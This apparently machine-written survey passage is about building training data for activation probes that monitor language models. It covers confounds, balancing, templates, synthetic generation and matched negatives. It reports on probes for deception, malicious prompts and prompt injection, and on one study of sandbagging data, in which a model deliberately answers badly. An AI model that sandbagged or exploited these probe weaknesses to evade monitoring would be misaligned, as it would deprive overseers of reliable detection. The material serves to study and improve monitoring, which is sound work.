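Work on fine-tuning once suggested that a few counterexamples could be enough to counter a spurious correlation. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied the link between word overlap and entailment in MNLI. Only 727 of its 393,000 training examples were exceptions, in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis but didn't entail it. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a BERT model without pretraining was 49.9% accurate on HANS, a test set of such exceptions. A pretrained BERT of the same size reached 62.5%, and a large RoBERTa 77.1%.

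To test whether the exceptions were responsible, the researchers removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, but it did not change when they removed the same number of random examples. Most pretrained models were close to chance once the researchers had removed 6.4% of the training set, or about 25,000 examples, so the models had probably learned from many partial exceptions as well as the 727 complete ones.

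The number of examples needed also depended on the pattern. A dataset of question pairs contained 247 exceptions to the rule that two questions with the same words mean the same thing. On a test set of such pairs, no pretrained model exceeded 43% accuracy. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in each test set, the models soon reached 100% on HANS, which is built from a handful of templates, but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs even with almost 12,000 examples.

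There is little direct evidence on probes, and it is less encouraging. When Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, about 3% of the total, accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. But the test was harsh, because they had also added the affirmative versions of the test statements, which have the opposite labels and could bias the probe towards the wrong answers.

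The two-direction model gives a rough estimate of the share of negated statements that a difference-of-means probe needs in its training data. If a share r of each class is negated, the probe's direction is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2r)·t_P. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, the probe ranks negated statements correctly if 1 − 2r is below |t_G|²/|t_P|². If we treat the variance shares that Poulis and colleagues measured as squared lengths, r must exceed about 37% at layer 7. At layer 12, almost any share would work, although a small one would leave little margin for noise.

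Logistic regression probes may need fewer counterexamples. In the 2026 contests between pairs of properties, the number of counterexamples mattered more to these probes than their share of the data. Von Klinski and colleagues' logistic regression probe handled obedience well when a third of its data were counterexamples, but they didn't test smaller shares. None of these probe studies gradually increases the number of negated statements in a dataset of fixed size, a test that would show how many counterexamples a probe needs for polarity.

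### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't eliminate every spurious correlation without destroying what a classifier should learn. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a classifier can still memorise the word pairs. A classifier that has learned "very good" as a positive phrase will misread "not very good".

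Balancing pairs of words as well would block this shortcut, but longer phrases could then act as shortcuts. If the builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, each text occurs equally often with each label, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone could find a stopping point between too little balancing and too much.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether finding it would be desirable. When a text leaves something out, people assume what is likely, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a dataset that balances them away would prevent a model from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they object to treating it as a complete solution.

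A builder should balance confounds but not the features that determine the label. Topic and length can change without changing the sentiment, and *Informativeness and Invariance* regards correlations between such features and the label as especially troubling because they often fail to carry over to new domains. The combination of "not" and "good" helps determine the sentiment, so it should stay informative. This distinction often matters, since Joshi and colleagues argue that the label partly depends on most spurious features in language tasks. In a dataset of true and false statements about cities, a builder should not balance the combinations of city and country, because doing so would erase the difference between true and false.

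The worry about lost knowledge is also weaker for probes than for fine-tuned models, because the language model's knowledge of gifts or presidents stays in its activations. But the probe does lose cues that are often right. In the persona experiments on Llama, the model's true answer as an ordinary assistant was more probable than its false answer in character in 83% of pairs, so a probe that ignores probability loses a useful cue.

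Some of von Klinski and colleagues' results show this loss. In their original persona data, every true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt, so cues such as probability and the prompt itself help to separate them. On these data, using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, their probe had an AUROC of 0.945, while an older probe trained on honest and untruthful instructions had 0.982. When both true and false answers followed the persona prompt, their probe scored 0.900 and the older one 0.201.

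Some confounds also remain after a builder has dealt with the known ones. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on separate tests for probability, persona beliefs and obedience, but 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounds they haven't identified.

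## Varying wording, templates and prompt format

Balancing works for properties that a dataset builder can name and count, but wording has too many to list, from sentence order and punctuation to the phrase that introduces an answer. The builder can instead choose each text's wording without regard to its label, so that both classes have the same range of wordings.

### Paraphrasing both classes

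Builders often paraphrase examples because one class has too few. Suppose a builder has 100 deceptive replies and 400 honest ones, and uses a language model to write three paraphrases of each deceptive reply. Both classes now contain 400 texts, but three-quarters of the deceptive replies are paraphrases and none of the honest ones are. Any stylistic pattern the model introduces, such as tidy punctuation or a frequent opening phrase, is now a confound.

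In the difference-of-means model, let paraphrasing shift an activation by a distance c along w, a unit vector at right angles to the concept's direction u. If shares r⁺ and r⁻ of the positive and negative texts are paraphrases, the probe's direction is

θ = 2a·u + c(r⁺ − r⁻)·w

With a = 1 and c = 3, this comes to 2u + 2.25w. An original deceptive reply scores 2, while a paraphrased honest reply scores −2 + 2.25 × 3 = 4.75, so the probe ranks the honest reply as more deceptive.

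The second term is zero when r⁺ = r⁻. The builder could make the two equal by replacing 300 of the honest replies with one paraphrase each, which keeps all 400 honest situations. The deceptive class still has only 100 situations, because paraphrases add new wordings but no new situations.

Both classes should be paraphrased with the same model, settings and instruction. The instruction shouldn't mention the label, since asking a model to rewrite "this deceptive reply" can encourage it to exaggerate the deception. Even a neutral instruction can affect the classes differently if the model corrects false statements, softens threats or refuses to rewrite harmful text. Relabelling a sample of the paraphrases and counting the failures in each class would reveal this. When the paraphrase of one member of a minimal pair fails, dropping both members keeps the classes matched. Each paraphrase should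 also be in the same train or test set as its original.

### Crossing templates with labels

Templates need the same treatment. If true statements are plain sentences and false ones are answers to questions, a probe can learn the difference between a sentence and an answer. Crossing means that every template occurs with every label:

| Template | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "Paris is in France." | "Paris is in Japan." |
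| Question and answer | "Where is Paris? In France." | "Where is Paris? In Japan." |
| Unusual word order | "In France, Paris is." | "In Japan, Paris is." |

System prompts, chat markup and answer formats should vary in the same way. In von Klinski and colleagues' original persona data, for example, the system prompt revealed the label. Chat markup also reveals it if one class comes from chat logs and the other from plain documents, because only the chat logs contain the markers that open each turn. Answers can be letters, single words or full sentences, as long as each format appears equally often in both classes.

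Five templates, four system prompts and three answer formats make 60 combinations, but the builder doesn't have to cover them all. They can draw one combination at random for each minimal pair and use it for both members, which removes any effect the combination has on both equally from the difference between them.

A template can also change how the concept appears in the activations, as polarity does for truth. Let the average difference between positive and negative texts in template t be 2a·u + v_t, where v_t is specific to that template. Training on equal numbers of texts from K templates gives a difference-of-means direction of 2a·u plus the average of the v_t. If the v_t are equally long and at right angles to each other and to u, the length of that average shrinks as 1/√K.

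The table shows the resulting AUROC within a single template when 2a = 2, each v_t has length 6 and the noise has standard deviation 1.

| Templates in training | New text, same templates | New template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 36 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Adding templates lowers the probe's score on held-out examples from the training templates and raises its score on new templates, with both approaching 0.92. A builder who checks only the first score would conclude that the extra templates did harm. Real templates probably overlap more than these do. If so, a probe will transfer better between similar templates, but averaging won't remove an effect that all the training templates share.

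### When rewording makes true and false harder to separate

Varied training text helps only if the model's activations still separate the classes in that text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this for truth. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Zurich, took statements and question–answer pairs from four datasets and altered them in five ways:

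- one to five random typos
- a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*
- negation
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained new probes on each altered version of a dataset and tested them on held-out examples from the same version, so a low score means that the probe failed even though its training data matched the test data.

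They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. On simple true and false statements, probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for linear probes on the simple statements and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. More negative slopes mean faster decline.

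| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the values are mainly useful for comparing models. The largest Llama model declined fastest. Gemma's flat slopes may indicate robustness, but a probe that never worked would also produce a flat line. The reported uncertainty for Gemma's MMLU slope is also zero.

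On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, separation started out better but declined about as fast.

Negation had almost no effect on the retrained probes. This supports the view that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of their training data, not because the activations lacked the information. Translation lowered AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would predict.

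The other declines suggest that more varied training data can't recover the whole loss, although the experiment may overstate it. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, where another layer might have worked better. Random typos can also damage the name or number that makes a statement true. None of the alterations is an ordinary paraphrase, which the researchers considered difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

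### Training on typos

The closest direct test of surface variation as a training method also concerns typos. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish malicious from benign prompts, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. The researchers then added typos to the test prompts, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. This changed about three characters per prompt, mostly near the end.

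For the second row of the table, the training prompts in both classes had random combinations of similar errors. For the third row, the researchers appended the same passage of about 30 tokens to every prompt and read the probe at the end of that passage.

| Probe | TPR at 1% FPR, clean prompts | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean prompts | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on prompts with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
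| Clean prompts, fixed ending | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Training on errors recovered 8.4 of the 12 points lost, without reducing performance on clean prompts. The fixed ending recovered nearly all of the loss, because the effect of a typo is strong but local. Across three models, the activation at the mistyped token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that change remained about ten tokens later. An error in the last token of a message has no later tokens over which to fade, and changing a final question mark to a slash moved that token's activation by 76% of the typical angle between two unrelated prompts.

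Averaging over more tokens helped when the errors were close together but not always when they were spread throughout the message. A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points when the errors were near the end. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points, a small neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8, and a probe that learned which tokens to weight most lost 3.8.

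The test used the same types of error as the training, so it doesn't show whether training on typos helps with other kinds of rewording. Kumar's success with training on several writing styles is broader evidence, but little evidence isolates the effect of ordinary paraphrases or the number of templates. A clean test would train one probe on a single wording or template and another on several, using the same number of texts, and compare their accuracy on wordings that neither had seen.

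### A deception probe that ranks in reverse

Answer format may have contributed to an unusually bad failure of deception probes. In August and September 2026, one researcher published two small studies of responses that Apollo Research had collected from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the responses were free-form dialogue from role-play. Others were multiple-choice answers with a fixed structure, taken from tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly to look less capable.

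The researcher ran these texts through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and averaged the activations over each response. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on the sandbagging data, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging data scored at least 0.99 even on the smallest model, which suggests that surface cues may separate honest from sandbagged answers.

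The second study replaced every sandbagging response with the same stock sentence, changing only the selected answer. The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been used in designing the study. The researcher trained a separate probe for each way of averaging.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, stock sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
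| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The stock sentence raised one score and lowered the other, and neither probe did better than chance with it. Using it also removed the original reasoning and changed the response's length, so the results can't show which change mattered. Removing only the structural tags made little difference in earlier trials. The source of the questions is another possible confound, since a classifier given only each example's question set would have an AUROC of 0.946.

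These results all come from one author and use text that the probed models didn't write. The second study's main test covers only one model. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the stock sentence barely changed the score when the probe averaged over the whole response.

The template model does not predict a reversal for unrelated formats. If v_t in a new format is at right angles to v_t in the training format, the probe gets weaker but still ranks examples better than chance. A score below 0.5 requires the two vectors to point in substantially opposite directions. Training on both formats would then partly cancel their effects, provided that deceptive and honest examples appeared equally often in each format.

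### Ending every text with the same words

Even when users' writing varies, a builder can control what the model reads after it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, built conversations around 5,202 true and false statements and probed two 8-billion-parameter models at the last token. Probes trained on short conversations that ended with the statement did poorly on longer ones in which the statement came earlier. Transfer improved greatly when every conversation ended with a fixed request to judge whether it contained a lie. A request to count letters also helped, but less.

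The request slightly reduced accuracy between some of the short formats. The researchers also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which removes threshold shifts, an advantage that a probe in use wouldn't have.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of such an ending matters. They appended different instructions to prompts from 13 benchmarks and trained probes at the last appended token, each time leaving out the dataset used for testing. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with appending nothing, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

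| Text appended | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B had no stated meaning, yet on Llama and Gemma they improved the ranking about as much as the real criterion. Qwen was already close to the ceiling, so its gains were too small for a useful comparison. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking for a classification, not from the criterion. But classifying by length lowered the score on Llama, while classifying by grammar raised it by 2.0 points, so the wording seems to matter.

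The effects also differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully raised AUROC from 80.9 to 88.4 on one set of harmful requests and lowered it from 82.8 to 63.4 on a set of prompt injections.

Naming the real classes had a clearer advantage at a strict threshold of 1% FPR. On Llama, the malicious/benign instruction raised TPR by 19.6 points, but the A/B instruction lowered it by 8.4. On Gemma, the malicious/benign instruction raised TPR by 24.2 points and the A/B instruction raised it by 17.6. Naming the classes is therefore the better choice for a builder who needs few false alarms, even though any two letters would seem to be enough judging by AUROC alone.

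The researchers offer a partial explanation for the gain on Gemma. Appending a classification instruction raised the average cosine similarity between difference-of-means directions for malicious prompts across sources, from 0.18 to 0.90. A direction computed from all but one source also transferred better to the remaining source, with AUROC rising from 0.74 to about 0.93. This can't explain the gain on Llama, where such directions already transferred with an AUROC of 0.93 when nothing was appended.

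### Which token the instruction can affect

In the August 2026 experiment that set 37 text properties against each other, naming the concept had almost no effect on probes. When two properties were perfectly correlated in training, an instruction to classify by one of them usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely more on that property. A probe that averaged over the passage barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced every token in it.

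The two results are compatible because the probes read different tokens. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so adding an instruction after the passage wouldn't change an average over the passage alone. David and Fomin probe activations at the end of the instruction, where the model has seen both the prompt and the request to classify it. In the August experiment, the instruction could have changed how the model represented the passage, but it mostly changed the answer the model gave afterwards.

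The same reasoning applies to probes that combine all the tokens, including the appended ones. David and Fomin found that these probes improved too, and the improvement can only have come from the appended tokens. What the appended text said often mattered little for these probes. One such probe's AUROC on Gemma rose from 90.8 to 95.3 with an unrelated fact and to 95.4 with the malicious/benign instruction.

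Poulis and colleagues report that instructing a model to assess correctness changed the directions of its truth probes and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

An identical ending can't correlate with the label, but it doesn't break correlations already in the data. If every malicious prompt in the training set is long, the activation at the end of the instruction may still reflect length. The August experiment posed this harder problem because its training data gave no indication of which property was intended, whereas David and Fomin trained on many datasets whose confounds probably differed. Repeating the August contests with a probe at the end of an instruction that names the intended property would show whether the instruction can make up for confounded labels or only makes a signal easier to read when the labels already identify it.

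## Generating examples with a language model

A balanced design with several topics and templates can need thousands of texts, and a language model can write them in hours. Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the training data for monitoring probes is almost always synthetic, because few labelled conversations exist for the behaviours most worth monitoring. But the language model that writes the examples, called the generator, tends to write each class in a different way, which creates new confounds.

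### From situations to messages

McKenzie and colleagues began by asking GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, and found that it relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes. They then split the task into steps:

1. Choose a topic, a user role and a type of impact. The final dataset covers 44 topics, 14 roles and 17 types of impact.
2. Ask GPT-4o for two situations with that topic and role, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, of similar length.
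3. Ask for one message per situation. Both messages must have the same tone, language, style and approximate length, and be as similar as the situations allow.
4. Have GPT-4o rate each message's stakes, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. Remove messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
5. Find the most telling words with a bag-of-words classifier and remove the messages that they dominate.

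For the combination of the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm, GPT-4o wrote about two classes. One discovers a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and the other has a composting project that is losing participants. The researchers then asked for a question in a vulnerable tone about each situation. In the first message, a coastal community desperately needs help to prevent irreversible damage. In the second, an anxious teacher wants to revive the students' enthusiasm.

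Requesting the same tone for both messages puts anxious language into the low-stakes class, where GPT-4o might not have used it otherwise. But only the high-stakes situation involves permanent harm, so words describing the type of impact, such as "irreversible", still correlate with the label.

The resulting 8,000 messages are roughly 20 to 200 words long. About 61% are in English, and the rest are in Hindi, German and French. The tests of transfer across language, length, tone and style described earlier used these variations.

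Generating the dataset took about three hours, with up to 100 requests running at once. The researchers spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including fine-tuning other models and failed experiments, so the dataset cost much less. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) put the cost of an example from the smaller GPT-4o mini at under $0.00006 in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. At that price, 8,000 examples would cost less than 50 cents, although GPT-4o is more expensive and this pipeline makes several requests per message. Checking the examples by hand is likely to cost more than generating them.

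### Word cues in a dataset that transfers

A bag-of-words classifier was 88.9% accurate on the synthetic training data, thanks to cues such as "crisis" and "whiskers". Yet the best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, social media posts and logs of tool use, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. A word-statistics classifier trained on the same synthetic data did far worse on the outside datasets.

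These results are compatible because the 88.9% measures how well words predict the label, not how much the probe relies on them. If we treat all the telling words in the difference-of-means model as a single correlate that matches the label in 88.9% of messages, then 2q − 1 is 0.778. The probe still classifies the exceptions correctly if a² is greater than 0.778b², that is, if the words move activations less than about 1.13 times as far as the stakes do. McKenzie and colleagues used more flexible probes, but the same principle applies.

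A classifier that counts words also learns nothing about words that never appear in training, and the outside datasets use very different vocabulary. The probe may be able to apply word cues to new vocabulary, because a language model's activations can represent "crisis" and an unfamiliar medical emergency in similar ways. Beating a word counter therefore doesn't prove that the probe detects stakes, since it might detect alarming language in general. The false alarm caused by "emergency" and the low scores caused by "minor wound" suggest that it responds to alarming language at least some of the time.

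The outside test was also easier than real use because the researchers, who labelled these datasets with GPT-4o too, discarded the ambiguous examples. The AUROC therefore measures performance only on fairly clear cases. Even so, the probes had many false positives on very short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?" They also missed cases in the tool-use logs where the stakes depended on the setting, such as routine stock prices that an agent supplies to a trading company.

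### Artifacts that a generator leaves

| Artifact | How it can follow the label | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | High-stakes messages keep using "crisis" | Fix the situation before asking for the wording, and ban openings already used |
| Refusals | The generator declines to write some harmful texts, and its apologies enter the harmful class | Ask for a fixed refusal word, drop both members of the pair and count refusals by class |
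| Class-specific length | Deceptive replies include a long excuse | Request the same length for both classes and count the tokens afterwards |
| Low variety | Most of the harmless requests are about cooking | Assign a topic, role and setting to each request |
| Wrong labels | An intended low-stakes message describes a real danger | Label the text separately, without showing the intended label |
| Identifiable style | One model writes the positives and another the negatives | Use the same generators in the same proportions for both classes |

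To limit stock phrases, Checkervarty listed 25 already-used openings in each request and instructed the model to avoid them. Specifying each example's setting in the request also increases variety, because a model given the same general request a thousand times tends to return to the same few situations.

Dropping refusals keeps apologies out of the data but can create another confound. If a generator refuses the most dangerous requests, the harmful class contains only milder ones. The builder can use a second generator for the missing topics, but that generator should write the examples of both classes for those topics. Otherwise its style will correlate with the label.

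Filtering can also unbalance a dataset. If a labeller rejects 300 positives and 50 negatives out of 1,000 pairs, dropping the partner of every rejected text keeps the topics matched but removes up to 350 pairs.

### How much the choice of generator matters

Checkervarty compared four generators on three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. A general prompt gave each generator a definition and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives the mean AUROC of probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, each trained on 590 generated conversations.

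| Generator | High stakes, general | High stakes, detailed | Harmful reply, general | Harmful reply, detailed | Follows instruction, general | Follows instruction, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.712 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.789 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.878 | 0.926 | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.665 | 0.841 |
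| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.680 | 0.710 |

No generator was best in every case. Llama's high-stakes data produced the worst probe with the general prompt and the best with the detailed one. For instruction following, the detailed prompt improved the probes by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the generators but by only 0.03 for Nemotron. A generator that works for one concept may therefore not work for another.

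The detailed prompt was written with knowledge of how the test sets were built, so its advantage applies only to builders who can describe the text they will use their probe on. With the general prompt, adding more text from the same generator sometimes made the probe worse. For instruction following, the AUROC with Llama's data fell from 0.778 with 80 conversations to 0.712 with 590, plausibly because a larger sample lets the probe learn patterns specific to the generator more precisely.

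Mixing text from several generators improved the high-stakes probes, made no difference for harmful replies and lowered accuracy for instruction following. Mixing should help when each generator leaves different artifacts, but it can also dilute good examples with poor ones. Another method used ten rounds of attacks by language models to find examples the probe misclassified, then added those examples to its training data. This raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. However, the probes were no better than the best probes trained on examples from ordinary prompts.

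Generated text also differed from real text in ways that more examples didn't fix. Probes trained on real conversations from the same source as a test set approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. When the training conversations were generated to resemble that test set, AUROC typically levelled off at about 0.95 for high stakes, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.84 for instruction following. Better descriptions narrowed this gap in some cases, and prompts that a language model wrote after seeing conversations from the test source raised the final AUROC by up to 0.23. Part of the advantage of real conversations may come from confounds they share with the test set.

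Another choice is whether the probed model writes the examples itself. Text from any other writer is called off-policy. Checkervarty cites Kirch, Dower and colleagues, whose 2026 study of off-policy training data found that the effect of the generation strategy varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. This fits the weak results for instruction following, where a fluent and polite reply can still fail to do what the user asked. The choice of writer should matter less for high stakes, because the stakes usually come from the user's situation, and the probed model doesn't write the user's messages in real use.

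### Separating the generator, the labeller and the test

If the same model writes and labels the training examples and also labels the test set, a probe can score well by copying the model's mistakes. Suppose the model's only mistake is to label every routine hospital message high-stakes, and these messages make up 10% of the test set. A probe that copies this mistake but is otherwise correct has a measured accuracy of 100%, though it is right only 90% of the time. A probe that detects the stakes perfectly has a measured accuracy of 90%, so a builder who compares the two scores would choose the worse probe.

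A separate labeller reduces this risk because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the generator. It also helps to test on text from another source, because held-out generated text contains the generator's stock phrases and style. But changing the source of the text doesn't fix problems with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues tested on outside text but used GPT-4o to label both the training and test data, so their probes may have learned GPT-4o's criteria.

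None of the four generators in Checkervarty's experiment was GPT-4o, but the high-stakes tests used four of the same outside datasets with their GPT-4o labels. The general prompt still gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, so the transfer doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o having written and labelled the training data. This is only a partial check, because different language models may make the same mistakes and because Checkervarty used examples from the test sources to decide when to stop training.

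For the other two concepts, Checkervarty accepted a test example only if two labels matched the intended one. The labels for instruction following came from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Checkervarty also checked 30 to 40% of the examples by hand. Even a small hand-labelled sample can expose a mistake that all the models share.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses pairs from 14 language models made by five companies, covering 17 concepts. It keeps a pair only if every contributing model agrees on the label, which leaves about 250 pairs per concept. Unanimous agreement does not guarantee a correct label, since a label correction still removed one pair for the concept of exfiltration. Requiring unanimity also favours obvious examples, and a probe trained only on those may have a poorly placed threshold for borderline text.

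### Choosing the negative examples

Automated pipelines can now build a probe from little more than a concept's name or description. What the probe learns depends largely on how the pipeline chooses its negative examples.

| Pipeline | Negative example | What can still follow the label |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | A low-stakes message with the same broad topic, role and tone | The particular situation and its vocabulary |
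| Wu and colleagues | The probed model's ordinary answer to an unrelated instruction | The writer, genre and subject |
| *Geometric Evolution Maps* | A sentence on the same topic without the concept | The wording |

All 500 concepts in *AxBench* share their negatives, so producing them takes little work. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 positive and 72 negative examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives, which are answers that include the concept. The Gemma 2 model under study wrote the negatives, answering without any special instruction. Which model wrote an example therefore predicts its label perfectly in the training data, as Spanish did in the first section's code example.

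Genre can also correlate with the label. The instructions for the positive examples all belong to the concept's genre, while those for the negatives are 70% general text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a concept such as a syntax error, all the positives may come from coding tasks, but only 15% of the negatives do.

In the difference-of-means model, the direction for concept c is

θ_c = 2a_c·u_c + d

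where d is the difference between the two writers and is the same for every concept. If the concepts' own directions are roughly at right angles and equally strong, averaging over all 500 concepts shrinks their part to about 1/√500, or 4.5%, of its usual length. The average is then close to d, and subtracting it from each direction would remove most of the writer's effect. It would also remove anything that the concepts have in common. Having GPT-4o mini write the negatives as well is simpler and avoids this loss.

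On the benchmark's test, difference of means had a mean AUROC of 0.942, logistic regression 0.940 and a bag-of-words baseline 0.914. Wu and colleagues say the baseline exploits statistical biases in generated text. But many of their concepts are about specific words, so counting words is sometimes the right way to detect them. We therefore can't tell from the small gap between the baseline and the probes how much of the probes' performance comes from the style of the generated text.

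The test includes harder negatives that use a related word in another sense, but the training data does not. If the concept were financial banks, such a negative could mention a river bank. Adding these negatives to the training data would penalize the probe for relying on the word rather than the meaning.

### Matching sentence structure

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used much closer negatives for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote two texts that imitated its sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. The setting, such as sports or politics, changed every five examples.

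GPT-4o then relabelled the texts using a prompt that the researchers had refined until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, leaving 8,296 to 15,350 texts per concept.

One template has a woman saying firmly that she wants some girls to understand something. In the ambitious version, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while in the other, Sarah needs her followers to see something. The structure is similar, but the names, verbs and goals differ, so a probe can still use word choice to predict the label.

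A probe for ambition was 87% accurate on the average of the token vectors that enter an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, before its first layer. Each of these vectors depends only on its own token, so the average is close to a bag of words. A probe on the last token at layer 15 was 91% accurate. Imitating sentence structure had therefore left strong word cues in the data.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes with random labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the original probes relied on a meaningful link between activations and labels. But random labels also break the link between the label and any word cue, so accuracy would also fall for a probe that relied only on word cues.

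A test on longer text is more informative. For each concept, the researchers generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, only two of which express the concept. On average, the output of the last-token probe for ambition rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. The pattern disappeared with averaging over all the preceding tokens. The last-token probe can therefore locate ambition within a story, although words that give the concept away in the two sentences could produce the same result.

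### Absence or opposite

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses the negatives that most closely match their positives. An AI agent builds a probe by writing 25 pairs of short sentences. The sentences in each pair should be identical except for the word that expresses the concept, and the probe reads the activation at that word. This controls the context almost completely, but a probe built from 25 pairs with the same few words may detect those words rather than the concept.

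Such swaps often compare a concept with its opposite, as when the agent contrasts female with male, but other pipelines compare a concept with its absence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for personality traits, extracted automatically from a written description of each trait. One extension extracts separate vectors for the two ends of each Big Five personality dimension, so introversion, for example, has its own vector and is not defined only as the negative of extraversion.

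Whether the negative examples are neutral or opposite affects the probe's threshold. Suppose extraverted text scores 1, neutral text 0 and introverted text −1. A probe trained on extraverted and introverted text would have its threshold at the midpoint, 0, so noise would push about half of all neutral text above it. With neutral negatives, the threshold would be 0.5. Most text that a monitor processes is neutral, so the training set needs neutral examples even if it also includes opposites.

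## Matching harmful prompts with benign prompts on the same topic

People who build probes for harmful requests often take each class from a different dataset. A common combination is AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The source dataset then predicts the label perfectly. Topic and phrasing predict it almost perfectly, because Alpaca contains few requests about crime and each dataset has its own style. This is the code example at q = 1, but with several confounds at once.

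Simple classifiers can exploit these differences. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) ranked prompts by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.688 on AdvBench and Alpaca, versus 0.534 on a matched dataset. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained a classifier on the weighted word counts of 100 prompts from each source. The classifier separated other AdvBench prompts from harmless prompts in a third dataset with an AUROC of 0.976.

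### Probes trained on unmatched prompts

In *False Sense of Security* (2025, later published in the Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what probes learn from such data. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

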